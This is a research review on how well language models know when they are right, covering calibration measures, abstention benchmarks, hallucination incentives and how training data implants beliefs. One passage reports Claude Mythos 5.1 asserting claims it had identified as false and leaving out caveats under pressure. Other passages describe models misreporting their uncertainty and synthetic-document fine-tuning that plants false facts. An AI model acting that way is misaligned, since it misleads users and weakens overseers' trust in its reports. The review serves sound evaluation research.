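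Accuracy after abstention measures what such a threshold would achieve. A researcher drops a chosen share of the answers, starting with the least confident, and computes accuracy on the rest. If Model A abstains on half of the ten questions, its accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If it abstains on two, the dropped answers come from the five at 0.6, and its expected accuracy is about 65 per cent. Plotting accuracy against the share dropped gives an abstention curve. Model B's expected curve is flat at 60 per cent, because its answers all have the same confidence and can only be dropped at random.

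The curve reflects both how much a model knows and how useful its confidence is, so its starting point, the accuracy before any abstention, matters. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on trivia questions, using token probability as the confidence score. At 50 per cent abstention, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's final accuracy was higher, but confidence-based abstention raised Llama's accuracy by about 26 points and Gemma's by about 17.

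| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Does confidence match the rate of success? | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | How far is each confidence from the outcome? | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUROC | Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy at 50% abstention | How accurate is the more confident half? | 80% | 60% | 100% |

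### Measures from psychology

A model can get a higher AUROC just by being better at the task. Suppose a model has to say whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. If it can't tell at all, half its answers will be right by luck, and no method of judging confidence could identify them. As the task gets easier, the model has more evidence for both its answers and its confidence. Psychologists had the same problem when studying people and addressed it with signal detection theory, which models how an observer distinguishes two kinds of case using noisy evidence.

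The theory represents the evidence on each trial as a number. Sentences with a missing "the" tend to produce higher numbers than intact ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The observer answers "missing" whenever the number exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model reports as altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it reports as altered. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a *d*′, the difference between the two *z* values, of about 2. If the model starts to report sentences as altered more readily, its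 rates might rise to 0.93 and 0.31. Its accuracy would fall from 84 to 81 per cent, but *d*′ would still be about 2, because only the model's cut-off for reporting an alteration has changed.

Meta-*d*′ measures confidence on the same scale as *d*′. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind an answer to judge that answer, would need to produce a model's confidence ratings. Researchers can calculate it from those ratings because an ideal observer's *d*′ and cut-off determine the whole ROC curve. Dividing meta-*d*′ by the model's actual *d*′ gives the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

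A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. A ratio below 1 means that some of that evidence has been lost. Fleming and Lau, for example, interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a 30 per cent loss. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings contain information that the answers do not reflect, which could happen if a model noticed a mistake only when rating its answer.

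Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the missing-word task and, in two other tasks, asked them to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether it came from speech or writing. The models answered 10,000 to 20,000 items per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of the evidence when rating its confidence. AUROC mostly followed task difficulty, with a correlation of 0.9 with *d*′. Mistral's model had a higher ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek's had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC.

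The ratio also has flaws. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using data from people doing two-choice visual tasks. When the task was easier, AUROC and meta-*d*′ both rose by more than two standard deviations, while the ratio fell slightly. The ratio becomes unstable when *d*′ is close to 0, so Rahnev recommends tasks with a *d*′ above 1, or roughly 69 per cent accuracy. Even with 400 trials per person, the ratio's reliability across days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Rahnev still considers it a good default because no other measure was clearly better, but warns against automatically reading a value below 1 as lost evidence or one above 1 as extra evidence. Unsteady cut-offs for confidence can lower the ratio, and mixing easy and hard items can raise it.

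### Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition

Most tests for language models give more than two options per question. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ratio to such tests by splitting each question into two-option questions. It pairs the correct option with each wrong one and presents every pair in both orders, so a four-option question becomes six two-option questions.

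The method has two steps. First, the model answers each question and gives a confidence, which the researchers sort into a fixed number of ratings. They tabulate how often each rating goes with a right or wrong "A" and a right or wrong "B". Second, they calculate the model's sensitivity from its answers alone, and they fit a signal-detection model to the table. The fit requires accuracy to rise with every step in confidence, as it would for an ideal judge of its own answers, and gives the sensitivity such a judge would have needed to produce the table. The score is this second sensitivity divided by the first, so it closely resembles meta-*d*′/*d*′.

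Wang and colleagues tested the method by scoring GPT-3.5 on eight sets of questions, from mathematics to business ethics. With plain verbal confidence, the new score varied across the sets by about 1 per cent of its average, compared with 63 per cent for ECE and 73 per cent for AUROC. They take this stability as evidence that the score has removed the effect of task difficulty. But this assumes that a model judges its answers equally well in every subject, and a score that missed real differences would be just as stable. The variation in AUROC is also surprisingly high. It could not exceed about 38 per cent if all eight values lay between 0.5 and 1, so on at least one set the model must have tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

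The score depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the model's confidence. GPT-4 averaged 0.36 with plain verbal confidence and 0.72 with agreement among repeated answers, so the score describes the model and the method together.

### Open-ended answers

An open-ended question such as "Where was Anna Keller born?" has no second option, so it gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for calculating *d*′. Researchers can relabel the answers "right" and "wrong" and use those as the two alternatives. Servajean and Servajean accept that this is possible but warn that it may break the assumptions behind meta-*d*′. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the measure as strictly limited to two-choice tasks. Cacioli explains that after relabelling, *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever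 the model does.

Cacioli instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether it is right:

score = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H* is the entropy of right and wrong answers, and *I* is the amount by which knowing the confidence lowers it. For Model A, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and it averages 0.85 bits once the confidence is known. The difference of 0.12 bits gives a score of about 0.13. Model B scores 0. Small samples inflate the measure because some pattern always appears by chance, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores 2,000 times and subtracted the score that the shuffled data produced.

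Unlike meta-*d*′, this measure does not assume bell curves and works with any kind of question. But it does not compare a model with an ideal observer, so it cannot show how much of the available evidence the model failed to use. In Cacioli's experiments, it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did, so it had little practical advantage there.

### How scores can mislead

The choice of bins can change ECE even when the model's answers and confidences stay the same. For example, a model might give five answers with 0.6 confidence, two of them right, and five with 0.8 confidence, all of them right. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall in separate bins. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.2 in each, so ECE is 0.2. With two bins divided at 0.5, all ten answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is 0.

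Narrower bins avoid such cancellation, but they leave fewer answers in each. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a good model rarely has a confidence below 0.25 on a question with four options, so the lowest bins are nearly empty and their measured accuracy is mostly due to chance. The paper instead uses 11 bins with equal numbers of answers for 1,000 questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. These methods are improvements, but according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate calibration error from limited data without assumptions. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if researchers computed them the same way.

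A highly accurate model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 97 per cent confidence has an ECE of only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) calls such low values deceptive but reports ECE anyway because it is easy to interpret and earlier work uses it. Reporting AUROC as well would reveal the problem, since this model's AUROC is 0.5.

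AUROC has a similar weakness when a test mixes easy and hard questions. In the earlier example, a model gave the correct birthplaces for 90 out of 100 famous scientists and 20 out of 100 local politicians. If it gives a confidence of 0.9 for every scientist and 0.2 for every politician, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.85. But within each group, its AUROC is 0.5. Researchers can detect this by scoring each group separately, but only if they know which groups to separate.

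When a model's confidence is nearly always close to the maximum, a threshold can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7 per cent of its answers to trivia questions, of which it got 57.2 per cent right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. In the same study, the entropy of the first token's probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.701, so the model did have useful information about its errors. Even models that avoid the maximum may use few values. According to Cacioli, more than 78 per cent of the responses on a scale from 0 to 100 in Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026) fell on three round numbers, which creates many ties and leaves most bins empty.

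If researchers leave refusals out of the scoring, a model can improve its results by refusing the hardest questions. To prevent this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random choice among the four options, at 25 per cent confidence.

All these measures also depend on the answers being marked correctly. Cacioli's first two versions used an automatic marker that often rejected a correct answer when it appeared inside a longer sentence. A check against human judgements showed that it had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. Those versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models' to the third most informative. The correlation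 between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and was zero on the other. About 18 per cent of the answers that the corrected marker rejects are actually right.

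## How well do current models know when they are right?

The best current models give useful estimates of whether their answers are right, but the quality of such estimates varies widely between models. The estimates are also worse on hard questions and in languages that are rare in training text.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to compare the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private, so that the questions could not end up in a model's training text. A quarter of them require spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest test word-for-word recall of well-known books, or concern details that a model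 has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each model took the test three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer. According to the prompt, 25 meant a random guess. For comparison, one human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question. GPT-5 Low, Standard and High are the same model with different amounts of reasoning before the answer.

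| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
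| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because its Brier score was slightly lower before rounding. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The case for Claude is stronger when accuracy is taken into account. If each model had simply stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, Claude's Brier score would have been 0.182 and Gemini's 0.143. Both scored 0.103, so varying confidence from answer to answer improved Claude's score by 0.079 and Gemini's by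 0.040. The human volunteer's score improved by 0.103, more than any model's, although one person is weak evidence about people in general.

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guess baseline of 0.1875, which is hard to beat at their accuracy of 55 to 69 per cent. Against a baseline of constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, scoring 0.367 against a baseline of 0.247. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25 per cent or above 80 per cent, and its accuracy barely rose with its confidence.

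The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25 per cent confidence but were right far more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

ConfidenceBench did not include the Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tested these on a set of factual questions that they may decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is

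net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Declined questions and partly correct answers count as zero. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was 81 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus was right slightly less often, on 36 per cent of questions, but it declined to answer more often and had the best net score, 4.8.

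Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 33, and Claude Fable 5 led a later one with 43. In another, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

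Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

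Most of the improvement came from knowing more answers. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give a fully correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. On the original questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 73 per cent. This doesn't prove that the models' judgement got worse, because the questions a stronger model still misses are harder, and its errors on them may be harder to detect.

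Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, also reports that the model declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1's net score at 57 on the public questions from the same test, compared with 43 for Fable 5.1 in the company ranking. Anthropic also marked answers without a "partly correct" category, so scores from different testers are not directly comparable.

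A low hallucination rate alone does not show good judgement. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of only 4 per cent on the revised questions, but neither is among the top three entries by net score. The third-placed entry has a net score of 64, so neither model can have answered more than about 66 per cent of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to know relatively few facts, has a hallucination rate of 8 per cent, presumably because it declines most questions.

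### The incentive to guess

In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests lead models to answer when they would do better to decline. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". As Jackson and colleagues summarise the argument, this scoring rewards guessing and reinforces overconfidence during post-training.

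Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right if it says that Anna Keller was born in Königsberg. On an ordinary test, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0, so the model should guess. It should do so even at a 1 per cent chance. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and declining is better. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right and *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer, guessing earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when

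*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence. A three-point penalty raises the threshold to 75 per cent.

The calculation is sound, but it is useful only if a model can tell a 30 per cent chance of being right from an 80 per cent one. GPT-5 gave many wrong answers although the prompt told it that declining was better. It could have acquired a habit of guessing in training, as expected from the incentive argument, or it could have been unable to tell which of its answers were wrong. The net score does not distinguish between these explanations. Changing the marking scheme would help with a habit of guessing, but if a model is right 39 per cent of the time and can't identify its errors at all, its best policy under a one-point penalty is to decline every question.

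A model that declined every question would be useless, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42 per cent of the questions. A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model more cautious overall without making its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The size of the penalty is also hard to set, because a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine can do far more harm than one in a pub quiz. With a three-point penalty, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would score higher than that if it answered just half the questions correctly. Developers could state the penalty in the prompt, but a model would need reasonably calibrated confidence to apply the threshold.

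Better marking could teach a model to withhold more of the errors that pretraining produces, but it cannot supply the missing facts.

### Hard questions and African languages

Models can be much worse at judging their answers outside English. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared English with 16 African languages using seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 exam-style questions per language, professionally translated from English. With token probability as the confidence score, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. With verbal confidence, it was lower in both, at 0.71 and 0.54.

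Verbal confidence was also less well calibrated than token probability in the African languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 compared with 0.429. In English the two were about equal. The models sometimes chose different answers under the two prompts, but verbal confidence still had the higher error when the answers were the same. The difference was small on a second test, in which models judged whether one sentence followed from another.

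The models were only half as accurate in the African languages as in English, so the questions may simply have been harder for them. To test this, Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often more than 5,000 other models had got them wrong, then dropped the easiest until English accuracy fell to the level in the African languages. The gap in AUROC almost disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

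When Grimbly compared questions of the same English difficulty, however, between 54 and 91 per cent of the gap remained, depending on how difficulty was measured and the questions were weighted. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison does not show whether their confidence was weaker or the questions were harder. Machine translation of the questions back into English closed about a quarter of the remaining gap, which suggests that reading the language was part of the problem.

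If a model had to make no more errors in an African language than it makes in English, it could answer only 7.6 per cent of the questions on average and would have to pass on the rest. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered about 51 per cent. Grimbly adjusted the confidence scores to match accuracy in each language, which cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. The share of questions the models could answer within the English error limit did not rise, because the adjustment changed the scores but not the order of the answers.

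Liu and colleagues report that small models tend to be overconfident on every kind of task, and larger ones mainly on hard tasks. In one study they describe, models that debated each other over several turns grew more certain, until both sides stated chances of winning that could not both be right. In another, models struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed, although people in the same study could.

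### Do size, post-training and reasoning help?

Larger models usually judge their answers better. On ConfidenceBench, each Claude Opus model had a better (lower) Brier score than the Sonnet model of the same generation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than the larger GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all the model families. Size also helped more in English than in African languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model that Grimbly tested, accuracy rose from 55 to 82 per cent in English but only from 30 to 39 per cent in the African languages. The gap in AUROC between English and the African languages was therefore wider for the larger models.

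The effect of post-training on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. Grimbly cites a 2023 study in which the confidence chat models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but Grimbly found no such advantage in the seven newer open models. Another study Grimbly cites found that training models to follow instructions raised their confidence in many languages, including some absent from the training examples, with little or no gain in accuracy. This would explain why a model can sound as confident in languages it handles poorly as in those it handles well.

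Evidence on whether more reasoning helps models judge their own answers is mixed. GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. Its accuracy rose by less than two points, so most of the improvement came from better confidence estimates. The high setting scored 0.121, no better than standard. These differences are fairly small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.016 at the low setting.

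Results on factual questions are less encouraging. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77, 78 and 79 per cent of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' revised test at three increasing levels of reasoning. Its net scores of 64, 65 and 67 imply a hallucination rate of 57 to 59 per cent at every level. More reasoning helped the model answer a few more questions correctly but didn't make it noticeably better at declining the ones it couldn't answer.

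Other studies found that reasoning did harm or made no difference. Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found long written reasoning made models' self-assessments less accurate even as it improved their answers. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones did similar harm. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer on AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built around unanswerable questions.

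These results can all be true. Reasoning can help a model catch a calculation error, which should improve its confidence estimates on questions like those in ConfidenceBench. It helps less with a birthplace the model never learned, because reasoning can't supply the missing fact. A long chain of argument may even make a guess look well supported. Fu and colleagues found that a model grows more certain as its solution gets longer, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

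### Faithful calibration

A model can also misreport its own uncertainty. Faithful calibration means that the uncertainty a model expresses, in numbers or in words such as "probably", matches its internal uncertainty. Ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy instead, and a model can have either without the other.

Suppose a model's internal confidence in the answer "Königsberg" is 60 per cent. If its stated confidence is also 60 per cent, that statement is faithful, even if such answers are right only 30 per cent of the time. Now suppose a model's stated confidence is 60 per cent for every answer and 60 per cent of its answers are right, but its internal confidence ranges from 20 to 95 per cent. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but mostly unfaithful, because it usually doesn't match the internal confidence.

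Liu and colleagues conclude from several studies that both open and closed frontier models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully. Specialised prompts and existing calibration methods did not solve the problem. Telling a model in its instructions that it has good metacognition consistently helped, as did rewarding accurate self-assessment during training.

The size of the shortfall depends on what researchers count as internal uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples but assigns it a token probability of 0.5, then "I'm certain" is faithful by the first measure and exaggerated by the second. Researchers also use probes to measure how much information about correctness is missing from a model's words. For Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence on trivia questions was barely better than chance, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports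 an AUROC of 0.805 for a probe on the last layer and 0.837 for one on a middle layer. The activations therefore contained far more information about correctness than the stated confidence did, but the probes may have picked up information that the model does not use as a measure of uncertainty.

Newer models may be better at describing some of their internal processes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, was about as accurate as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision. The study tested reports of the reasons for a choice, not confidence in a fact, so it does not contradict the poor results on uncertainty.

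A model may also express more certainty than it has because its instructions call for it. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from the instructions that set up the conversation, and found that it did so more often than other recent Claude models. In some cases, the model identified a claim as false in its written reasoning, such as that the moon landing was faked, but asserted it in its reply anyway because it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic also examined an early version's activations in conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Some of these activations contained signs of an important caveat that the model left out of its reply.

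## Do models learn which sources in their training data to trust?

Someone who has read four biographies that give Anna Keller's birthplace as Königsberg can dismiss a careless web page that names Berlin. A language model could similarly learn less from text that looks unreliable during training, or it could learn both claims and choose between them only when a user asks. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests media literacy in language models, points out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. This makes it harder to compare sources directly, so a model would have to judge them by what it has already learned.

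### An experiment with tagged sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions per person about details such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. In most questions, a random alias replaced the person's name. For example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

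Separate pieces of training text, called definitions, linked an alias to a person. Each consisted of a tag, the alias and the name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings of six characters, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand. The experiment had three steps:

1. In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions with two different tags, along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, one might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates.
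2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable one, and some a tag it had never seen.
3. The researchers then asked all six questions about the new aliases, and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition.

The model did better on aliases it had learned with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, because there were no questions to answer and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage must have changed how the model learned from later text, an effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. Averaged over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groupings of people, the difference was small but statistically significant. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind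 an alias.

The difference also depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy, and it vanished when they predicted nothing. When the tags were right for 95 per cent of people, the model relied on them too much. It absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true ones with the mostly unreliable tag, although its training questions contradicted the false ones. Even when a tag appeared only on false definitions, the model still learned from them, as in the first stage its answers were slightly worse with those definitions than with no definition at all.

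The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. But the test requires background knowledge that small models may lack, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom, so this trend doesn't show that larger models are better at judging sources. In a simpler version of the test that used numbers instead of people, a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch showed a weak effect.

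When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable source, it should have preferred that source to an unknown one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. In a variant that combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The main experiment therefore shows that the model learned to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, but not that it learned to trust the reliable source more than an unknown one.

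### How could training teach a model about sources?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms, which could both be at work. One involves gradients, which give the direction in which training should adjust the parameters to predict a piece of text better. After the first stage, the adjustment that helps the model predict a definition with the reliable tag might also improve its answers to questions about that alias. The researchers compared the gradients for definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on, and found that they were more alike when the definitions had the reliable tag.

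Theory predicts that training encourages this likeness more when each adjustment uses only a few examples. As predicted, the effect weakened as the number of examples per adjustment grew, and it almost disappeared when each adjustment used the whole dataset. But the model also learned less of everything in those runs, so it is unclear why the effect weakened.

The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learn to draw mainly on the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations during a question to predict which tag had introduced the alias. The probes failed with the standard word order, so the model is unlikely to identify, while answering, whether a fact came from the reliable source or the unreliable one. If it doesn't, a model could learn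 less from an unreliable source and still be unable to report that it was unreliable.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes implicit meta-learning as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains the other training data. This describes what the model achieves, but either mechanism could produce that result.

Something similar may happen in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more efficiently when training documents came with their web addresses. Scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones, so the benefit did not depend on the meaning of the site names. The models may have learned which sites were useful, as Pythia did with random tags, or the addresses may only have helped them group related documents, regardless of quality.

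### Training on documents marked as false

Models can largely ignore a plain warning during training, even though it is a clearer clue than a random tag. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that called a claim false. Average belief in the claims still rose from 2.5 per cent to 88.6 per cent. Without the warnings it rose to 92.4 per cent, so the warnings prevented only about 4 per cent of the increase. The models could understand the warnings, because they recognised the claims as false when the same documents were in their context rather than their training data.

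Slocum, Minder and colleagues had already found much the same in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false fact as true, and a second model trains on them. In most of their experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 such documents about one false fact. The false facts ranged from plausible news events to "egregious" errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

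They then added various markings to the training text:

| Marking | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the document is synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood | Lower for egregious facts only |
| A longer notice identifying the false parts | Lower for egregious facts only |
| A label calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious facts only |
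| An instruction to pretend the fact is true, before a document | Prevented for egregious facts; lower on one test for others |
| An instruction to pretend the fact is true, before a chat | Prevented for every kind of fact |

When asked directly, models easily recognised that the marked documents were false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models either don't use this ability during training, or use it and absorb the claim anyway. They suggest that the instruction to pretend works because training then changes how the model plays a role and leaves its ordinary, truthful answers unchanged.

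The training objective suggests a simpler reason why warnings fail. A model trains by predicting the next token, and after the warning it still has to predict a long text in which cakes bake at 450 °F. Making "450" more probable improves those predictions whether or not the text is true. The model could learn to expect "450" only after a warning, but nothing in the training text penalises it for giving the same answer elsewhere.

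The results of Krasheninnikov and Mayne are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared two sources and found that their model, Pythia, learned somewhat more from one of them. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues measured how much models believed a claim after training on it, and belief can be high even if a warning reduces it a little. The training also differed. Pythia had seen many questions whose answers contradicted the definitions marked with the unreliable tag, so ignoring those definitions would have improved its predictions. Heeding the warnings in Mayne's fine-tuning documents had no comparable benefit.

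Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test closer to Mayne's, replacing the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. The model did better on the "is" definitions when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. Ordinary language therefore somewhat influenced what the model learned, but not consistently.

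### What makes a false fact stick?

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models learn more from documents that look credible. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. This made no difference to how strongly the models believed the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic. None of the versions cited a source with a bad reputation, so the experiment does not show whether models would discount such a source.

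The number of documents and the plausibility of the false fact mattered much more than the source. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and egregiously false facts needed the most. Documents that repeated the fact clearly and consistently worked better than vague ones. The probability that the original model gave to the false version also predicted how well training would implant it, accounting for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most tests. Models therefore resist some false content, but mainly because it conflicts with what they have already learned and much less because of who is making the claim.

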